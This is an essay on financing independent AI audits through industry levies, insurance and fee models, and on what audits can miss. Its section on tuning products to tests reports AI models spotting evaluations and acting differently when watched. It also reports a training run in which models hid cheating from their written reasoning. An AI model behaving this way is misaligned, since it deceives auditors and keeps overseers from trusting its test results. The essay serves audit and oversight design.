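In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokerage firms. Developers would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Industry money would pay for skilled staff and computing power. A board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the federal government would oversee the body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body, but that its funding plans were unclear.

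According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. Other critics object to self-regulation altogether. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner called it "not viable" and predicted conflicts of interest, and the technology analyst Carmi Levy called Hassabis's idea a "self-serving roadmap", as quoted in Fortune (2026).

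Henein's objection is more about who governs the body than who pays for it. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, tries to keep the industry's money while limiting its power. Board members without business ties to the industry would outnumber its representatives by two or three seats. (FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry.) The board's own full-time staff would examine developers and their models, including models used only internally.

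Thomas would charge companies that sell computing power, rather than developers directly, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set minimum and maximum charges as percentages of spending on computing. Charging these companies would spread the cost widely and reach foreign models that run on American computers. But developers would still have some influence, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and build AI models.

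Under his proposal, a new independent board member would need majority support from both the industry members and the existing independent members. This should keep out people whom nobody in the industry respects, but the industry members could also use it to block a well-informed critic.

### Letting an insurer send the inspector

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would inspect the developer, or hire specialists to do it, and would lose money if the inspection was too lenient. For example, if an insurer covers a developer for a single $1 billion claim and its inspector puts the chance of that claim at 1% a year, the insurer needs about $10 million a year in premiums to cover its expected losses. If the true chance is 3%, those premiums will fall short by an average of $20 million a year, so the insurer has a good reason to find a better inspector.

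Insurers have funded safety testing before. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL, the American product-testing company, in 1894, when electricity was new and dangerous. Car insurers still fund an institute that rates cars for safety. Weil argues that an amendment could add an insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act.

Insurance works least well for catastrophes. An insurer can't lose more than its capital, so it has no more at stake in losses beyond that than an ordinary auditor does. Weil accepts this and wants public oversight to continue for extreme risks. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as the owners of American nuclear reactors must.

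Insurance-led inspection also works badly for harms that nobody notices, because people who don't know a product has harmed them won't make a claim. It therefore suits cyberattacks and other visible accidents much better than discrimination. Weil would at least make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, so that others could look for what the insurers missed.

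### What drug companies' fees did to the FDA

American drug companies have paid for much of the FDA's review work since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. FDA staff do the reviews, so a company pays without choosing its reviewer. Makers of medical devices, including AI devices, pay similar fees under a 2002 law. In recent years, fees have funded nearly half of the FDA's budget and roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

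The money made reviews faster. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In return for the fees, however, the FDA had agreed to meet deadlines.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs just before those deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely than others to have safety problems later, such as severe warnings or withdrawal from sale. Hard cases take longer, which may explain part of the difference, but the researchers also found signs that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion.

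Faster approval can also save lives. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 56,000 years. On these figures, the programme did more good than harm, even if some of its last-minute approvals were mistakes.

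The trade-off would be different for AI. A patient can die because a drug is late, whereas the developer of a chatbot delayed by two months usually loses some sales. A law could also require AI developers to pay fees without promising them a decision by a certain date. If it did set a deadline, it should let the reviewer extend it when the evidence is incomplete.

The rules on how a reviewer can spend its fees also matter. For the first ten years, the FDA could use the fees only to review drugs before approval, not to watch for problems afterwards. A similar restriction would suit AI developers that want quick releases, but it would leave the reviewer little money to study how people misuse a model once it is on sale.

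### A fee that pays for the auditors' regulator

US public companies pay a yearly fee to support the PCAOB, the body that oversees their auditors. Each company's share depends on its market value, and the smallest companies pay nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, must approve the PCAOB's budget (about $400 million in 2025), so the companies don't decide how much the PCAOB can spend.

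But the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found that 39% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, down from 46% a year earlier. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because PCAOB deliberately picks many risky ones. Even so, hired auditors were still not reliably careful after 22 years of industry-funded inspection.

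A PCAOB-style fee is still worth having for AI, because somebody needs to check the auditors under any of the seven arrangements. Brundage and colleagues recommend such an "auditor of auditors". California may get a very small version. The California Assembly's *AB 1405*, an analysis of the state's proposed register of AI auditors, describes a special fund in the state treasury. The fund would presumably pay for running the register, not for audits.

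### The EU's fee for large platforms

The Digital Services Act has a similar division. Platforms hire their own auditors, and the European Commission charges them a separate fee for supervision. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that it charged €54.8 million in 2025, an average of about €2.3 million for each of the 24 services then on its list, and that every company paid on time.

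The Commission's supervision cost €42.6 million that year and took the equivalent of 138 full-time staff. The Commission sent more than 80 demands for information and imposed the fine on X. It spent less than the €58.2 million it had expected because it hired people later than planned. The surplus will count towards its costs for 2027.

No company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the year before. A company would therefore have to make a profit of about €4.6 billion before it owed the average fee for one service, and a company that made a loss owes nothing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) explains that the cap takes account of companies' ability to pay, and it requires companies below their caps to cover whatever the others don't pay.

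Snap, the owner of Snapchat, confirmed that it would pay nothing in the first year, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* reported that X and Amazon were also due to pay almost nothing. Meta complained that loss-making companies escaped the fee even if they had more users or made more work for the regulators. The complaint was reasonable, because a company's losses do not make its platform easier to supervise.

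Meta and TikTok went to court over their 2023 fees. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission*, the EU General Court annulled the Commission's decision on TikTok's fee in September 2025, but on a narrow point. The Commission had divided the cost according to each service's monthly users, which it estimated with data from two outside firms. The court accepted that the Commission could use one method for everyone, but ruled that it should have set out the method in a formal regulation, which the European Parliament and member states could scrutinise first, rather than in an annex to each company's bill.

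The court did not fault the duty to pay or rule on TikTok's other arguments. It let the fee stand for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final, because immediate refunds might have left the Commission without money for supervision. The judgment is under appeal. *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission has meanwhile put off setting out a method for counting users. Eleven cases over the fees were pending in March 2026. In the newest ones, companies also challenge the use of a whole group's profits to set the cap, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

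An AI levy could avoid some of this if the law set out the whole formula and based it on figures that companies already report to tax authorities or investors. Companies would probably sue anyway, but the reviewer would keep its money during the lawsuits, as the Commission has.

### Dividing a $60 million bill

Suppose three developers must together pay $60 million into a fund. A spends $20 billion a year on AI, and B and C spend $10 billion each. Their total spending is $40 billion, so a 0.15% levy on that spending raises the $60 million. A pays $30 million, and B and C pay $15 million each.

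Now add the EU's cap of 0.05% of profit, along with its rule that the remaining companies cover any shortfall. Suppose A makes a profit of $100 billion, B makes $20 billion and C makes a loss:

| Developer | AI spending | Fee based on spending | Profit | Most it can owe under the cap | Fee with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | $30 million | $100 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
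| B | $10 billion | $15 million | $20 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| C | $10 billion | $15 million | Loss | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$40 billion** | **$60 million** | | **$60 million** | **$60 million** |

C now pays nothing for its audit, and A pays five-sixths of the bill. If A's profit fell to $80 billion, its cap would fall to $40 million and the fund would be $10 million short. If all three made losses, the fund would collect nothing.

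Losses are common among frontier developers. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Such losses may soon affect the EU's fee, because ChatGPT must comply with the Digital Services Act's strictest rules by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. If OpenAI makes a loss for the whole year, it will owe no fee for the following year, and the profitable platforms will pay for ChatGPT's supervision.

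Spending is a better basis than profit for an AI levy. A company that spends $10 billion on AI can afford $15 million for audits even if it makes no profit. Spending is also a rough guide to how much a reviewer has to examine.

A $60 million fund looks big enough to start with. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. If full audits of the six companies in the White House accord needed about 32 people, their pay would take a little over half of the fund, leaving the rest for computing power and administration.

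### Would a levy bring problems of its own?

A fund with three payers depends on all of them. If A stopped building frontier models, the fund would lose half its income, or B and C would have to pay twice as much. A reviewer might hesitate to publish a report that could drive A out of the business. A compulsory levy removes the simplest threat, which is to stop paying after a bad report. A reserve worth one year's spending would give the reviewer time to adjust if a payer stopped contributing. Developers could still lobby together for a smaller fund, so some tax money would be useful as a second source.

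That kind of lobbying is easiest when a fee is about to expire. Congress has to renew the FDA's drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its goals with the industry that pays the fees. The current fees expire in September 2027. An AI levy should have no expiry date, and its formula should raise the budget automatically as spending on AI grows, within limits like the ones Thomas proposes. Politicians could still abolish the scheme. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to close the PCAOB and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate dropped the idea.

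Small companies would probably do better under a levy than under direct hiring. A start-up that spends $200 million on AI would pay $300,000 under a 0.15% levy. If a full audit cost $2 million, the start-up would pay all of it under direct hiring, while a pooled fund would cover most of it with larger companies' money. The law could also exempt small developers from the levy but not the audit, since a small company can build a dangerous model. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argue that compulsory outside assessment would also help small developers by creating a larger and cheaper market for expertise that big companies can hire in-house. A levy would not compensate a start-up for the time its engineers spent answering an auditor's questions, which could be a burden for a company with 20 staff.

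The most serious practical worry is losing good auditors. A fund that assigned auditors at random might send a specialist in biological weapons to test a model's hacking skills. It could instead draw at random from a short list of firms qualified for each kind of test. A developer could object to a firm with a conflict of interest but not request a particular one. The fund could also rotate firms every few years rather than every year.

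Auditors' salaries matter too. The European Commission had money to spare in 2025 and still took longer than planned to recruit. A fund that paid auditors civil-service salaries would probably lose many of them to the companies they audited.

A single fund would also become the main customer for every frontier auditor. A firm that it rejected might have to close, even if the fund's real objection was to its unusual methods or unwelcome findings. The fund should publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting firms and allow appeals. It could also set aside part of its budget for outsiders who want to test something the fund didn't ask about. Five percent of a $60 million fund would provide $3 million a year.

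## What can an honest audit still miss?

Every statement in an audit report could be accurate, and the product could still harm people in ways the auditor had little chance of finding. This could happen even if an independent fund sent a skilled auditor with no ties to the developer, and the developer cooperated fully.

### Failures too rare to find

An auditor who runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures can rule out only failure rates above about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a product failed once in every 1,000 uses, the chance of 3,000 clean results in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If people use the product 10 million times a day, the audit result still allows up to about 10,000 failures daily, though the true number may be much lower.

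For *n* tests without a failure, the limit is:

**Highest failure rate that fits the tests** = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies this to software that reads financial documents, and finds that showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 error-free trials. Drug companies use the 3 ÷ *n* shortcut for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. To show that the product with 10 million daily uses fails less than once a day, an auditor would need about 30 million clean tests, equal to three days of real use.

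The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Three thousand rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than 3,000 different questions. If the auditor tests the hospital's hiring tool only on applications from nurses who trained in the United States, a perfect record is little evidence of how the tool treats nurses who trained abroad.

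Safety tests also tend to ask a model each question only once or a few times, although its answer can change from one attempt to the next. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent identical prompts to several models many times and found that models with similar scores on ordinary tests had substantially different failure rates.

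*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that testing two safeguards separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole system, unless the developer assumes something about how their failures are related. If each safeguard fails at most 0.1% of the time and the failures are unrelated, both will fail together at most once in a million uses. But a trick that defeats one safeguard may well defeat the other, in which case both could fail together more often.

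Forecasting can help auditors estimate risks that a small test doesn't reveal directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a dangerous answer, even if it had not yet done so, then projected how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce one. When they forecast the risk from 90,000 prompts using 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is useful as a warning, but a forecast within that range could still predict 1,000 failures a day when the true figure is 10,000. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

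### Which kind of fairness?

More data can't settle what a bias audit should measure. Suppose the hospital's hiring tool predicts who would do the job well. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 in group A and 30 in group B would do well. These shares are the groups' base rates. The table shows one outcome for group A and two possible outcomes for group B:

| | Group A | Group B, equally reliable | Group B, equal error rates |
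|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 10 of 50 | 6 of 70 | 14 of 70 |
| Share of suitable applicants rejected | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants selected | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| Share of those selected who are suitable | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

In the middle column, the tool's selections are as reliable for group B as for group A, but an unsuitable applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to be selected as one from group B. In the last column, the error rates match, but only because the tool selects eight more unsuitable people from group B. A manager would have good reason to trust its selections from group B less.

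No cleverer design can avoid this conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the quantities are tied together:

**Share of unsuitable applicants selected** = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*] × (1 − *m*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *r* is the share of selected people who are suitable, and *m* is the share of suitable people whom the tool rejects. If two groups have the same *r* and *m* but different *b*, the result must also differ between them, unless the tool makes no mistakes.

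Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the software's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

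The auditor, or someone else, therefore has to choose a measure of fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching the measure to the decision. For example, equal rates of wrongful detention matter most when a court detains people, while a doctor reading a risk score needs it to mean the same thing for every patient. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against ever using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

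New York City made the choice for its auditors by requiring the impact ratio. The drawback is that, with these base rates, even a tool that made no mistakes would select 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, a ratio of 0.60. But "suitable" usually means that a manager gave someone a good rating, and managers can be biased. A city that distrusts those ratings has a decent reason to look at selection rates instead. Such choices belong with legislators more than with auditors. Where the law doesn't specify a measure, auditors can follow Bogen's advice to define an unacceptable result before running the test, which at least stops anyone from picking the most flattering measure afterwards.

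### When the product changes

An audit covers one version of a product, with particular instructions and a particular use, and any of these could change the next day. The company that sells the hiring tool might switch to a newer model from its supplier, or add an instruction to favour applicants with "recent experience", which would count against carers who took years out. The hospital might start using the scores to decide whom to promote. The audit would still be accurate about the tool as it was tested, but the tool would no longer be used in that form.

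Small changes can matter too. Broadwater found that failure rates varied with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. An engineer might adjust it without thinking of the change as an update.

OpenAI released two versions of Astra within about three months, which is faster than a yearly audit cycle. Bogen recommends that auditors state which version they examined. Customers can then see that an audit is out of date, but not whether the new version is worse.

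### What different kinds of access reveal

Auditors with no inside access can learn a lot by asking a product questions and recording its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this "black-box" access as the minimum for an audit and notes that it works on any kind of model and provides direct evidence of what the system does. Auditors can calculate an impact ratio from outputs and applicant records alone.

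Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe what other access adds:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Measure failures and compare groups | Causes, and behaviour the tests don't trigger |
| Company records, such as code, training data and internal test results | Check how the company built the product, and aim tests at known weaknesses | Anything that staff didn't write down |
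| Model internals, such as its numerical weights and its activity as it answers | Attack the model more effectively, retrain it to expose hidden abilities, and study how it reaches an answer | The company's decisions, and often the training data |

Auditors also need access to a company's staff, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none if nobody is there to explain them. This may be why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. But the legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the idea "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An auditor who starts with no conflict of interest could develop one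 after a year of working alongside the company's staff.

Black-box testing, which examines only a model's outputs, is enough to find out that a chatbot gives the wrong polling hours. Outputs are much weaker evidence when a model might behave well only during tests, and access to its internals, such as its weights, is then more useful.

### Tuning a product to the test

A company can improve its audit result without cheating and without improving its product much. Suppose a vendor builds 20 versions of a hiring tool, calculates the impact ratio of each on last year's applicants, and sells the version with the best ratio. Part of that version's lead is probably luck, which won't carry over to next year's applicants. Checking the ratio before release is still good practice, but the auditor needs to use records that the vendor didn't use to choose the version.

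A language model may be able to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 records, some from tests and some from real conversations or coding sessions, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest.

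A model that can identify a test when asked may not behave differently during one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The evaluator was right to decline, since a good result would have been impossible to interpret.

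Models may also behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. Krywko reports that in August 2026 the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be setting them. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned this in their written reasoning, but newer ones did not, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

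Examining a model's internal activity may help auditors when the model behaves differently during tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real-use prompts in six models. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Both methods require access that most auditors don't get.

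Auditors also read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, and training can make that reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the reasoning as well. According to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not feed into any product. Terms related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, how often the model mentioned cheating stayed about the same.

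An auditor who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. The result comes from one small run, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it should affect how auditors read good news. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging, especially if the testers checked the finished work as well as the reasoning.

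### Audits that changed products

Despite these limits, audits can lead companies to fix problems. The best-known example is Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three companies' face analysis services. The services misclassified the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Such errors were easy to overlook because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set.

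By the 2019 follow-up, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen at all three companies. The follow-up also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, and their services still misclassified about 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. Five companies are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that public criticism reduced errors more than general technical progress did. However, the follow-up used the same photographs, so the three companies may have improved more on those faces than on others.

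Microsoft reported that Copilot's election answers improved after the October 2026 test. Someone could check this claim by repeating the original questions and adding new ones that Microsoft has not seen.

### Checking again after release

Continuous monitoring draws on far more cases than any audit, and they come from real use, but the failures are hard to pick out. If a product fails once in a million uses, 10 million daily uses produce ten failures. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless uses would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, and somebody would have to review them. Monitoring therefore works best for failures that software can recognise reliably, such as an attempt to enter a forbidden system.

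Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Samples of real use can show whether the tests were realistic, but a developer can't collect them until customers start using the model, and by then the harm may have begun.

Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester imagined, but they are a poor guide to how common a failure is because many failures go unreported. Guidance on drug safety advises against estimating the frequency of a side effect from voluntary reports. Incident reports also miss harms that nobody notices, such as most unfair rejections by a hiring tool.

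Repeat testing is the most practical way to handle changes to a product. A developer could rerun a core set of tests automatically whenever it altered the model, its instructions or its settings, and call the auditor back for a new use or a large drop in the scores. Keeping some questions the same allows results to be compared, and replacing others makes the test harder to train for. The auditor should keep the new questions secret until after the test, and could use a tool such as EvalDetectBench to check how easily models recognise them. Even if a new version passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be 0.1%.
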